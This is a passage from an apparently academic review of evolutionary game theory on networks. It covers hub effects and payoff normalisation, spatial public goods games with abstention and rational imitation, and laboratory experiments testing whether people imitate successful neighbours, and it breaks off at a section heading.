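A participation cost subtracts a constant from every payoff in the game. Such a shift affects the rule used by Santos and colleagues when agents have unequal degrees, although they had stated in a footnote that it does not. Tomassini and colleagues showed that adding $b$ to every payoff adds $b(k_j - k_i)$ to the payoff difference between agents $j$ and $i$. Setting the punishment $P$ to zero therefore assumes that a game between two defectors is worth exactly as much as no game.

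Shifting payoffs upward can also affect cooperation. When Tomassini and colleagues added 5 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, some runs ended with high cooperation and others with mass defection. The likely reason is that a defecting hub still earns a high payoff after its neighbours copy it. With 20 defecting neighbours it now earns 100, so they keep copying it, and the outcome depends on which strategies the hubs happened to play early on.

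In *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009) proposed a compromise between summing and averaging payoffs. They subtract the most a player can guarantee itself in a single game from each of an agent's payoffs before adding them up. This amount is $P$ in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and $S$ in the snowdrift game. A hub can still earn more than others by doing well in many games, but not merely by playing many games, and adding a constant to all payoffs no longer affects the dynamics. With this correction, scale-free networks kept part of their advantage, with cooperation lower than under plain sums but clearly higher than under averages.

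When $P = 0$, the correction subtracts nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, so it doesn't change the summed payoffs that Santos and colleagues used there. But in their snowdrift games, it subtracts $S$ from the payoff of every game. The correction is also a choice of baseline, much like the choice of a participation cost, and a modeller who thinks that maintaining contacts reduces payoffs could defend a different baseline.

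Luthi and colleagues also objected to dividing by the larger degree. Suppose $S = P = 0$ and a cooperator has only defecting neighbours, each of whom has three neighbours, all cooperators, and so earns $3T$. If the cooperator has three neighbours, it copies the defector it compares itself with with probability $3T/3T = 1$. If it has six, the probability is $3T/6T$, or one half. A cooperator facing more defectors is therefore less likely to switch, which protects hubs for a reason unrelated to their payoffs. Luthi and colleagues instead divide by the gap between the most the role model could earn and the least the agent could earn, which makes the probability 1 in both cases.

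### How robust the hub effect is

Even with summed payoffs, the cooperation that hubs sustain takes time to develop, and switching a few hubs to defection can disrupt it. Tomassini and colleagues report that at $T = 1.8$ cooperation always collapses at first and usually recovers, sometimes only very late in the run. After 10,000 rounds, they switched a few agents to the rarer action. This had no effect when they chose the agents at random. But when they turned between one and five cooperating hubs into defectors, defection could spread through the network, and about one prisoner's dilemma run in six and one snowdrift run in three had not recovered 6,000 rounds later.

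Copying the best neighbour also supports cooperation on these networks, but less reliably. In about a fifth of Tomassini and colleagues' runs at $T = 1.8$, cooperation never recovered from its initial collapse. Under this rule, cooperation is higher and steadier when players revise one at a time than when they all revise together, the opposite of Huberman and Glance's example. If a defecting hub has only cooperating neighbours and everyone revises together, all of them turn into defectors in a single round. If they revise one at a time, the first few to switch lower the hub's payoff before the others revise. Under proportional imitation, the two orders again gave similar results. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, an early response to Santos and Pacheco, had already noted that the benefit of these networks depends strongly on the update rule.

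Santos and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They report that their results hold under one-at-a-time updating, in populations from 100 to 100,000 agents, and with other copying probabilities that increase with the payoff difference and are zero when the role model did worse. None of these checks tests whether the results depend on summing payoffs rather than averaging them. Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009) later replied on that point in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* by treating unequal participation as part of the problem to be studied. In their prisoner's dilemma, the benefits that agents collect may be proportional to the costs they incur, and agents with different numbers of links no longer face the same game. Public goods simulations developed this idea further. This defence is fair where well-connected people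 gain more from having more contacts, but it doesn't extend to settings where contacts are a burden.

The same group's 2005 and 2006 results came from sparse networks. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts found that when agents have many neighbours on average, a fixed network with unequal degrees can't sustain cooperation, and agents must also be able to change their links.

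Some of the same researchers later recast the disagreement as one about what kind of dynamics a network produces. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, found that when every pair of neighbours plays a prisoner's dilemma, a population with equal degrees behaves as if it were playing a coexistence game, like the snowdrift game, and one with unequal degrees as if it were playing a coordination game, like the stag hunt. This fits the hub mechanism, in which whatever the hubs do tends to spread. It also means that more unequal degrees don't always help cooperators. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, found the best results at intermediate levels of inequality. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, studied scale-free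 networks in which an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, as in most real social networks. Under some conditions, compact clusters of cooperators sustained cooperation better than hubs did, and unequal degrees could even hinder it.

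## 2002–2021: public goods games played in groups

So far, agents on networks have played a separate two-player game with each neighbour, but in a public goods game a whole group plays at once. Each of $G$ players contributes either 1 or nothing to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by $r$ and split equally among all $G$ players, including those who contributed nothing. If $n$ players contribute, a free rider earns $rn/G$ and a contributor earns $rn/G - 1$. The game is linear because each contribution adds the same amount, $r/G$, to every player's share of the pool.

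A contributor gets back only $r/G$ of the 1 it contributes, so contributing raises its own payoff only if $r > G$. The group gains whenever $r > 1$. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of six people who each have a dollar and an experimenter who triples the pool. If everybody invests, each ends up two dollars richer, but each invested dollar returns only 50 cents to its investor. With two players and $r$ between 1 and 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with $R = r-1$, $S = r/2-1$, $T = r/2$ and $P = 0$.

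Suppose groups form at random in a large population where a share $x$ contributes. On average, $(G-1)x$ of a player's partners contribute, whatever the player does. A free rider therefore expects $r(G-1)x/G$, and a contributor expects the same amount plus $r/G - 1$. Under proportional imitation of randomly chosen members of the population, the replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \nu\,x(1-x)\left(\frac{r}{G} - 1\right).$$

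The bracketed term doesn't depend on $x$, so there is no mixed rest point. Contributors die out if $r < G$ and take over if $r > G$, and each outcome is the Nash equilibrium in its case.

### Copying someone in the same group

The result changes if players compare themselves only with members of their own group. Group members all receive the same share of the pool, so a free rider earns 1 more than a contributor, whatever the multiplier.

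In a single group with $G = 5$ and $r = 6$, each contribution returns 1.2 to the player who makes it, so contributing is the best action whatever the others do. If all five contribute, each earns 5. If one stops, its payoff falls to 4.8, but the other four now earn only 3.8. A contributor who compares itself with the free rider copies it with probability $1/\Phi$, while the free rider never copies a contributor. If players revise one at a time, the group always ends with nobody contributing and everybody earning nothing. That state is not a Nash equilibrium, because any player could earn 0.2 by contributing alone. Like the Cournot firm that raised its output, the free rider earns more than the others because it lowers their payoffs more than its own.

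Free riders can earn more than contributors in every group but less on average across all groups. In another example from Hauert and colleagues, there are two groups of ten and $r = 5$. One has eight contributors, who earn 3 each, and two free riders, who earn 4 each. The other has two contributors, who earn 0, and eight free riders, who earn 1 each. Over all twenty players, contributors average 2.4 and free riders 1.6, because most contributors are in the group with the larger pool. This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Free riding would spread if players copied only members of their own group, but contributing would at first spread if they copied anyone among the twenty.

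How large must a population be before its members stop acting like rivals in a single group? Suppose groups of $G$ form at random among $N$ players, who compare their average payoffs over all possible groups. A contributor has one contributor fewer among its potential partners than a free rider has, so its average payoff exceeds a free rider's by

$$\frac{r}{G} - 1 - \frac{r(G-1)}{G(N-1)}.$$

When $N = G$ this is $-1$, and as $N$ grows it approaches $r/G - 1$. For $G = 5$ and $r = 6$ it is zero at $N = 25$, so copying favours free riding in populations smaller than 25 and contributing in larger ones, although contributing is the best action at every population size.

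### When every agent hosts a group

On a network, each agent usually hosts one game, which it plays with all its neighbours. An agent with $k$ neighbours therefore plays in $k+1$ games, its own and one hosted by each neighbour, and uses the same action in all of them. Its payoff also depends on the actions of its neighbours' neighbours, since they play in some of the same groups.

If agent $i$ pays 1 into every game, it gets back $r/(k_j+1)$ from the game that agent $j$ hosts. Contributing raises its total payoff if

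$$r > \frac{k_i+1}{\sum_j 1/(k_j+1)},$$

where the sum covers $i$ and its neighbours. The right-hand side is the harmonic mean of the sizes of the groups in which $i$ plays. When everybody has $k$ neighbours, it is simply $k+1$. (Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi (2022), in *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations*, give a threshold of $(k+1)^2$, which leaves out what the agent gets back from its neighbours' games. Their conclusion that an agent's best action doesn't depend on what others do still holds.)

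Hauert and colleagues simulated the game on a square lattice of 50 × 50 agents, where every group has nine members. In each round, 80% of the agents could copy a more successful neighbour, with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. Contributors persisted when $r$ exceeded about 3.9, far below the 9 they would need in a large mixed population. When agents copied their most successful neighbour instead, the threshold was close to 3.

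The second figure follows from the payoffs at a straight boundary between contributors and free riders. A contributor at the boundary plays in three groups with nine contributors, three with six and three with three, so it earns $6r - 9$. A free rider at the boundary earns $3r$. The contributor earns more if $r > 3$, and if players copy their best-earning neighbour, the whole front row of free riders then switches to contributing at the same time.

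Proportional imitators need a higher multiplier because a free rider that switches alone will probably soon switch back, as in the prisoner's dilemma. At $r = 3.5$, for example, it earns 5, while the free riders on either side of it earn 12.8.

### Paying per game or in total

An agent with many neighbours plays in many games, so a modeller has to decide how much it contributes. It can contribute 1 to every game, so that a hub with 20 neighbours contributes 21, or it can contribute 1 in total, divided equally among its games. Francisco Santos, Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco compared the two rules in *Nature* in July 2008. A university press release, *Seeking the roots of collective cooperation* (2008), announced the work. Agents again copied better-earning neighbours in proportion to the payoff difference. Differences in the number and size of agents' games promoted cooperation, and so did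 differences in how much they contributed to each game. On scale-free networks, cooperation rose when every agent contributed the same total amount, however many games it played in.

The choice doesn't affect an agent's best response, because dividing the contribution by $k_i+1$ divides its cost and return by the same number and so leaves the harmonic-mean condition unchanged. It does have a large effect on what imitators see. An example is a hub with 20 neighbours who have no other links, where $r = 1.3$ and the hub and half of its neighbours contribute.

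| Each contributor pays | Hub earns | Contributing neighbour earns | Free-riding neighbour earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 into every game | −0.82 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| 1 in total | 3.18 | −0.33 | 0.34 |

In the first case free riders earn the most, so the hub may copy one of them. In the second, the hub receives a share from 21 games and contributes only 1 in total, so it earns far more than its free-riding neighbours and they copy it. Each neighbour that switches raises the hub's payoff by about 0.36, and the switching continues until everybody contributes. Nobody is then playing a best response, since contributing raises the hub's own payoff only if $r > 2.09$ and a neighbour's only if $r > 3.65$.

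Most of these agents gain nothing when everyone contributes. The hub ends up with 6.74 and each neighbour with −0.02, which is slightly less than a neighbour would get if nobody contributed. A neighbour puts half a unit into the game it hosts, while the hub puts only 1/21 into it. The neighbours keep contributing because the only agent they can observe is a contributor with a high payoff. Such a simulation can therefore have a high share of cooperators and a very unequal distribution of the benefits.

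The hub's influence again depends on agents comparing total payoffs. If they compared average payoffs per game, the hub in the second row of the table might copy a free-riding neighbour, because the hub averages 0.15 and the neighbour averages 0.17.

Hosting also assumes that all of a person's contacts belong to one group, which need not be true. *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* (2010) records groups separately from links, so agents play within their groups but still copy along their links, using the Fermi rule, the Moran rule or imitation of the best neighbour. Overlap between groups also matters. According to *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (2023), the critical multiplier falls as more of an agent's neighbours are neighbours of each other.

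In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, an agent still copies only a neighbour who earned more, but local custom affects the probability of copying. The agent compares the neighbour's action with the share of free riders in its own neighbourhood, itself included. Conformity can therefore make an agent more or less likely to copy a more successful neighbour, but can't make it copy a less successful one.

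### The option to stay out

Hauert and colleagues also let players abstain. An abstainer earns a fixed income $\sigma$, which is more than the zero each player earns in a group of free riders but less than the $r - 1$ each earns in a group of contributors. From time to time, $G$ randomly chosen players get the chance to play, and those who don't abstain form a group. A player left alone also gets $\sigma$. Players don't need to know who contributed, as they would to fine free riders.

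In a large mixed population with $r < G$, the three actions replace one another in a rock-paper-scissors cycle. When most players contribute, free riding earns more. When most players free ride, abstaining earns more. When most abstain, the groups that form are small, and contributing earns more again. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games* places this last change where the typical group becomes smaller than $r$. Free riders still earn more than contributors in every such group, but contributors earn more on average, as in the example with two groups of ten.

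Hauert and colleagues use proportional imitation of a randomly chosen player, which gives the replicator equation. The outcome depends on whether $r$ exceeds 2. When nearly everybody abstains, nearly all of the few groups that form have two members, and a contributor gets back $r/2$ of its own contribution. If $r \leq 2$, contributing brings no net gain even in these groups. Abstainers dominate for long periods, with brief bursts of cooperation, and the population always returns to universal abstention. If $r > 2$, there is a rest point at which all three actions coexist, and the population circles it on a closed path that depends on where it started.

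At the rest point, playing must earn $\sigma$ on average. If a share $f$ of those who play contribute, a group's average payoff is $(r-1)f$, so

$$f = \frac{\sigma}{r-1}.$$

With $G = 5$, $r = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, half the players who take part contribute. Setting the payoffs of contributors and free riders equal then gives about 46% abstainers, 27% contributors and 27% free riders. On average, a participant's group has about 3.2 participating players, including the participant, which is close to $r$.

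A more productive public good thus leaves a smaller share of contributors among those who take part. Free riding becomes more attractive as $r$ rises. At $r = 4$ only a third of participants contribute, which is enough to make playing as good as abstaining. Raising $\sigma$ increases the share of contributors.

Averaged over the cycle, all three actions earn $\sigma$, the same as everyone would earn without the public good. But the option to abstain keeps the population from getting stuck in universal free riding, where everyone earns zero.

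That guarantee requires an infinite population. In a finite one, random fluctuations push the population from one closed path to another until some action disappears, and imitation can't bring it back. If the contributors disappear first, abstainers take over. If the free riders disappear first, everyone ends up contributing, although any single player would then gain by free riding. If the abstainers disappear first, the game becomes compulsory again and everyone ends up free riding.

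The cycle also appears under other rules, but its course depends on the rule. In simulations of 5,000 players who copied anyone who did better, the oscillations were stable. Under best response, they die down and the population settles at a mix of all three actions. *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (2025) finds that adding imitation at the level of whole groups can also make the shares of each action settle within each group, unless a group starts with too large a majority for one action. Group-level imitation doesn't raise the long-run share of contributors in the total population.

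On the lattice, the option to abstain helped contributors more. With $\sigma = 1$, proportional imitators sustained some cooperation whenever $r$ exceeded 2, compared with 3.9 when everybody had to play. Typically, free riders surrounded clusters of contributors, and abstainers surrounded the free riders. Occasionally contributors broke through the free riders and spread among the abstainers, where they met little exploitation. At low values of $r$, these invasions formed waves that travelled across the lattice. When $r$ exceeded about 4.2, the abstainers died out and contributors survived without them.

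Again, more cooperation did not always mean higher payoffs. At low $r$, the average payoff on the lattice fell below $\sigma$, so the population would have been better off without the public good.

### Copying only what pays

An action that works for a successful neighbour may not be good for the player who copies it. *Rationality, Imitation and Rational Imitation in Spatial Public Goods Games* (Govaert, Ramazi and Cao, 2021) therefore proposes a rule called rational imitation. An agent finds the highest earner among itself and its neighbours, and copies that agent's action only if the switch would raise its own payoff, given what everybody else just did. Cartwright's players imitated at some times and improved at others, while a rational imitator switches only when copying would also improve its payoff.

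Agents that copy the highest earner may never settle in these games, partly because an increase in contributions can cause more free riding. Sakhaei and colleagues show this with an agent that is inclined to contribute because its highest-earning neighbours do. When some other agents start contributing too, their payments make a nearby free rider the highest earner in the agent's neighbourhood, and the agent now prefers to free ride.

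Govaert and colleagues prove that rational imitation on any network reaches, in finite time, a state in which nobody switches. In the linear game with one agent revising at a time, this follows because whether contributing raises an agent's payoff depends only on $r$ and the sizes of its groups. Each agent therefore has one action that is better for it whatever the others do. A rational imitator can switch only to that action and never switches back, so a population of $n$ agents stops after at most $n$ switches. The same argument would apply to proportional imitators who checked, before copying, that the switch would raise their own payoff.

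Govaert and colleagues also find that the rule can sustain high levels of cooperation at small multipliers. On the lattice with groups of nine, consider again a straight boundary between contributors and free riders. A contributor in the front row sees contributors in the row behind earning $8r - 9$, which is more than the $3r$ of the free riders opposite if $r > 1.8$. It therefore keeps contributing, although it would earn more as a free rider for any $r$ below 9. A free rider doesn't switch even if it sees a contributor earning more, because contributing would lower its own payoff. The boundary therefore stays where it is for every $r$ between 1.8 and 9. Under plain copying of the best neighbour, contributors would advance once $r$ exceeded 3.

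When all agents have the same degree $k$ and $r$ is below $k+1$, rational imitators can switch only from contributing to free riding, so any remaining contributors have contributed from the start. When degrees differ, some agents can also switch to contributing. For the hub with 20 single-link neighbours, contributing raises its payoff once $r$ exceeds 2.09. At $r = 3$ the hub could therefore learn to contribute from a successful neighbour, but its neighbours could not learn to contribute from it.

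The check also prevents the collapse in the group of five with $r = 6$. When one member stops contributing, the others see that it earns more than they do, but they keep contributing because free riding would lower their own payoffs. The free rider would gain 0.2 by contributing, but it keeps free riding because it sees nobody who earns more. The group therefore settles in a state where four of its five members contribute, which is not a Nash equilibrium.

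This protection requires more information than plain imitation, because a rational imitator must also work out what it would have earned from the other action. In the linear game, that means knowing the multiplier and the size of every group it belongs to. An agent that knows this could play its best response instead of imitating.

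## 2010–2026: do real players copy in proportion to payoffs?

Proportional imitation is a demanding claim about people, because it rules out every switch except copying a neighbour who earned more. From 2010 on, researchers tested it and other update rules by having students play at computers in place of simulated agents. After each round, the students saw what each neighbour had done and usually what each had earned.

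In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues had 400 biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn play a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds. The students played in groups of 16, each on a 4 × 4 lattice whose edges wrapped around so that everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other 10 they changed every round.

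As proportional imitation predicts, students were more likely to switch the further they had fallen behind the best-earning neighbour who had made the opposite choice. But they also switched when all their neighbours had made the same choice as them, which a proportional imitator would never do. Defectors whose four neighbours had all defected cooperated in the next round 25% of the time, over 1,400 such cases. Cooperators whose neighbours had all cooperated defected 28% of the time, though there were only 45 of those cases.

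At the start, 38% of choices differed from what copying the best neighbour would have produced, and this share shrank by about 4% per round. Since a random choice between two actions agrees with any rule half the time, Traulsen and colleagues infer that about 76% of choices were random at first, falling to about 30% by the end. In their simulations, imitators with this much randomness cooperate equally often whether their neighbours are fixed or changing. The students' cooperation also started at about 70% in both treatments and then declined with no significant difference between them. In the commentary *The Future of Social Experimenting*, Helbing and Yu (2010) conclude that exploratory behaviour prevents neighbourhoods from supporting cooperation over the time spans an experiment can cover.

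Because sixteen players leave little room for clusters, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each and used payoffs close to Nowak and May's. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with neighbours who changed every round, and 58 with new fixed neighbours. Cooperation began above 50% and fell within about 25 rounds to roughly the 20% seen with changing neighbours. When neighbours became fixed again, cooperation restarted at 32% and fell back.

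*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports a test in Zaragoza of the networks on which simulations had found the most cooperation. Of 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools, 625 played on a lattice and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. They played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and 59 with changing ones. Cooperation followed nearly the same course on both networks, dropping quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to about 30%.

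| Experiment | People | Neighbours each | Payoffs $R, S, T, P$ | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 240 fixed, 160 changing | 4 | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 70% falling to about 15% |
| Madrid | 169 | 8 | 7, 0, 10, 0 | over 50% falling to about 20% |
| Zaragoza, lattice | 625 | 4 | 7, 0, 10, 0 | about 60% falling to about 30% |
| Zaragoza, unequal degrees | 604 | 2 to 16 | 7, 0, 10, 0 | about 60% falling to about 30% |

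### What these results rule out

The lack of a lattice effect is evidence against the idea that players copy their best neighbour, but not against proportional imitation. When Grujić and colleagues simulated copying the best neighbour on a lattice the size of the one in the Madrid experiment, cooperation either died out or ended close to 100%, never in between. Roca and colleagues had found that under proportional imitation, a lattice makes almost no difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

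Proportional imitation explains the remaining cooperation less well. In the Madrid rounds with changing neighbours, about 20% of choices were cooperative throughout. If a large population starts with 20% cooperating under the same conditions, and everyone follows proportional imitation with $\Phi = 8 \times 10 = 80$, cooperation falls below 2% within 20 rounds. It falls because a cooperator who looks at a defecting neighbour has on average earned $10 + 21x$ less, where $x$ is the cooperating share. The defector earned 10 against that cooperator and also earned more from its other neighbours. Since cooperation stayed near 20% in the experiment, something other than copying must have kept restoring it.

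The Zaragoza result on unequal degrees is weaker evidence against the hub effect than it seems, because the software rescaled each neighbour's earnings to the viewer's own number of neighbours. This kept players from guessing how many neighbours others had. Suppose a cooperating hub has 16 neighbours, 8 of whom cooperate, and earns 56. One of its neighbours is a defector who has two neighbours, the hub and another defector, and earns 10. A simulated defector who compares totals would see 56 and might copy the hub. In Zaragoza the defector would have seen $56/16 \times 2 = 7$, less than its own 10.

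The pupils were in effect comparing average payoffs per game. Tomassini and colleagues had shown in simulations that the advantage of scale-free networks largely disappears when players compare averages, so pupils in Zaragoza who imitated others had little reason to follow hubs. The experiment was also too short to show the late recoveries of cooperation seen in some simulations. Still, the result shows that unequal degrees alone don't raise cooperation among people who can't see that hubs earn more in total.

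### Reacting to what neighbours did

Grujić and colleagues proposed that the students were following moody conditional cooperation rather than copying high earners. Conditional cooperators cooperate more when others do, a pattern known from earlier public goods experiments. Moody conditional cooperators' response also depends on what they did last. In Zaragoza, lattice players who had just cooperated did so again 46% of the time if no neighbour had cooperated and 58% if all four had, according to the straight lines that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted. For players who had just defected, the chance of cooperating fell from 35% to 20% over the same range.

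This rule does not depend on earnings, and it also explains why the network made no difference. Players respond weakly and almost linearly to the share of their neighbours who cooperate, so the population's average response depends almost entirely on the average share. If everyone followed the fitted lines, cooperation would settle at about 37% on the lattice and 39% on the other network. It fell further in the experiment, probably because some players gave up and became habitual defectors. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012) had used the same reasoning to predict, from the behaviour seen in Madrid, that the network would have no effect.

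Such a weak response also limits how far cooperation can spread. One more cooperator among four neighbours raises a cooperator's chance of cooperating again by only about 3 percentage points. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, found no positive contagion of contributions between neighbours. Fowler and Christakis reported in 2010 that cooperation spreads up to three steps, but their data came from groups that re-formed after every round, so their "steps" didn't correspond to distances in a fixed network.

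A large effect of a player's last action could come from a mix of habitual cooperators and habitual defectors rather than from moodiness. To check this, the Madrid team set aside the 44 players who nearly always did the same thing in the first part, and still found the pattern among the other 125. In Zaragoza, the computer made about a tenth of all choices because players ran out of time, and nine times in ten it repeated the player's previous action. If the fits include those choices, they account for about 8 percentage points of the difference in cooperation between players who had just cooperated and players who had just defected.

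### Why payoffs seemed to matter

Traulsen and colleagues had found that players were more likely to switch when the payoff gap was larger, while the Spanish teams found that payoffs were irrelevant. Members of all three teams then analysed their lattice data together in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro et al., 2014). They found that players did what their best-earning neighbour had done between 63% and 76% of the time. But the agreement was about as high when they kept each player's sequence of choices and shuffled the players' positions on the lattice, so that nobody could have been reacting to the new neighbours.

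The payoff gap is a subtler problem because it depends on what the neighbours did. With Traulsen and colleagues' payoffs, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earned €0.30 and a cooperator with three earned €0.90. If the best-earning defector nearby had €1.00, the gap was 70 cents in the first case and 10 cents in the second. A conditional cooperator who never looks at earnings is more likely to defect in the first case, since fewer neighbours cooperated. Switching will therefore rise with the gap even if nobody looks at the gap.

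To separate the two explanations, Grujić and colleagues compared only players with the same number of cooperating neighbours. Within those groups, the payoff gap no longer predicted switching any better than in the shuffled data. In their simulations, moody conditional cooperators produced a pattern that looked like payoff-based copying, but agents following the fitted Fermi rule didn't produce moody conditional cooperation.

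This is good evidence against a strong payoff effect but weaker evidence against a small one, because splitting the data five ways leaves fewer cases at each gap and the comparison used wide 99% intervals. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) had already compared the individual decisions of the same 400 students with fixed and changing neighbours, and found borderline evidence for imitation. The reanalysis does not rule out payoff-based copying in games with many actions, where responding separately to each combination of past actions would soon become complicated.

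### Learning rules that reproduce the behaviour

Moody conditional cooperation describes what players do from one round to the next, but not how they came to behave that way. In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) asked which learning rules would lead a population to it. They simulated 1,000 players, each with three traits, $q$, $a$ and $b$. A player who has just defected cooperates with probability $q$. One who has just cooperated does so again with probability $a + bx$, where $x$ is the share of its neighbours who cooperated. All players start with random traits and revise them after every round.

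Under proportional imitation, a player copies all three of its role model's traits. The results did not resemble the experiments. They depended strongly on the network, since everyone ended up defecting in well-mixed populations, while groups of cooperators could form around hubs on scale-free networks. Usually only one set of traits survived in each run, and which set survived varied between runs. The Fermi rule, copying the best neighbour and copying at random also failed to reproduce the experimental results, as did a gradual form of best response, which led to universal defection on every network.

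Only reinforcement learning worked, in which a player looks at its own results and nobody else's. The player has an aspiration level $A$, and after each round it calculates

$$s = \frac{\pi/k - A}{M},$$

where $\pi/k$ is its average payoff per neighbour and $M$ is the largest possible distance between a single game's payoff and $A$. If $s$ is positive, the player becomes more likely to repeat what it just did, and if $s$ is negative, less likely. With $R = 1$, $S = -0.5$, $T = 1.5$, $P = 0$ and $A = 0.5$, a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours out of ten averages 0.7, so $s = 0.2$. If it has cooperated twice in a row and learns at a rate of 0.1, it moves both $a$ and $b$ 2% of the way towards 1.

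With aspirations between $P$ and $R$, cooperation settled at about 30% on every network, and the traits converged to values compatible with those measured in Madrid and Zaragoza. When players adjusted their aspirations to their recent earnings, cooperation was about 20%. If players were satisfied with less than $P$, well-mixed populations ended in universal defection, and if they wanted more than $R$, cooperation settled near 50%.

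Cimini and Sánchez conclude that researchers should stop using many of the standard update rules to model people, and that much of the work based on them is "only adding confusion". That seems too strong, because they didn't test imitation combined with exploration. Their imitators never experiment, so the variety of traits was bound to shrink. This rules out imitation on its own, but the students in the 2010 experiments had already ruled that out by constantly switching spontaneously. Traulsen and colleagues had matched the average level of cooperation in their own data with a mixture of imitation and random choice. Reinforcement learning isn't the only other candidate, either. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the Zaragoza data with a model in which players weigh their own gain against conforming to a norm.

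### Hiding the neighbours' earnings

Hiding neighbours' payoffs tests more directly whether people use them. Kirchkamp and Nagel came close to this in 2007 by showing some players each neighbour's exact payoff and others only the average payoffs for cooperators and defectors. Behaviour didn't differ, but both groups could see which action was earning more.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, hid neighbours' earnings from some of the players. They had 144 people in Brussels play 50 rounds in groups of 16, again on a 4 × 4 lattice with four fixed neighbours. The payoffs were $R = 5$, $S = 0$, $T = 6$ and $P = 1$. Five groups saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and four saw only the actions. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within ten rounds in both treatments, and the distributions of cooperation and earnings across players did not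 differ significantly between them.

The difference was in who switched and when. The following probabilities come from the statistical model that Grujić and Lenaerts fitted to individual decisions.

| Neighbour's lead over the player | Chance of switching, earnings hidden | Chance of switching, earnings shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 29% | 29% |
| 10 points | 35% | 44% |

Players who couldn't see their neighbours' earnings couldn't have been responding to them, so the rise from 29% to 35% must be the side effect that the 2014 reanalysis identified. The further 9-point rise, which appears only when players can see those earnings, is the best evidence from these lattice experiments that people respond to a neighbour's success. It also fits the market experiments, where copying increased with the payoff gap. But even these players switched 29% of the time when there was no gap, whereas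 proportional imitation predicts they would never switch.

The effect may be less certain than the published significance levels indicate, because the model treats every decision as independent, although there were only nine groups and players in the same group influence each other. Grujić and Lenaerts point out that a player who sees a neighbour doing better may be reacting emotionally instead of deliberately copying what worked.

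In the same kind of model, players who saw earnings were somewhat less likely to cooperate, which makes sense because defectors earned more. In public goods experiments without a fixed network, Burton-Chellew and colleagues also found that people contributed less when they could see how successful others were.

The information players can see therefore limits which rules they could be using. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* (2021) calls for more experiments that vary this information, because imitation requires knowing other people's payoffs and self-evaluation doesn't. Some recent work has moved away from imitation for a different reason. When players have different partners, a strategy that works for one may not work for another, so copying seems less plausible. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025), which studies people who play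 more than one game at a time, instead models learning as introspection, in which a player compares its current strategy with another it could use.

### A case where fixed networks helped

However, Rand, Nowak and colleagues reported in 2014 that fixed networks can sustain cooperation if the benefit of cooperating is large enough. In their prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost to give its neighbour a benefit, and the ratio of benefit to cost must exceed the number of neighbours. Li and colleagues reported a supporting experiment in 2018.

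This could explain some of the earlier failures. For general payoffs, the ratio is

$$\frac{R + T - P - S}{T + P - R - S}.$$

The ratio was 3 in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, where everyone had four neighbours, and about 5.7 in Madrid, where everyone had eight, so neither experiment met the condition. The Zaragoza lattice met it, with the same ratio of 5.7 and only four neighbours per player, but cooperation still fell to about 30%.

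Grujić and Lenaerts chose their payoffs partly to test this condition. They used a ratio of 5 with four neighbours and expected 45% to 60% cooperation, based on the 2014 results, but observed 30% to 40%. If cooperators had been doing well in their neighbourhoods, they should have earned about as much as defectors, but defectors earned significantly more whether or not earnings were visible. Grujić and Lenaerts suggest that the ratio may have to exceed the number of neighbours by a wider margin before cooperation becomes stable.

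## 2014–2017: contribution and coordination games in which imitation misses Nash equilibrium

When imitators stop cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, they end in a Nash equilibrium. Giulio Cimini, Claudio Castellano and Angel Sánchez studied two games in which imitators have a harder time reaching one. Both games have many Nash equilibria on most networks, and the researchers asked which ones agents would reach by adjusting their actions round by round. They circulated mean-field equations and simulations in 2014. The simulations appeared in a journal in 2015, and the equations in 2017 with Cimini as the only author.

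Neighbours' contributions make an agent's own contribution less worthwhile in the first game (strategic substitutes) and more worthwhile in the second (strategic complements).

### One contributor is enough

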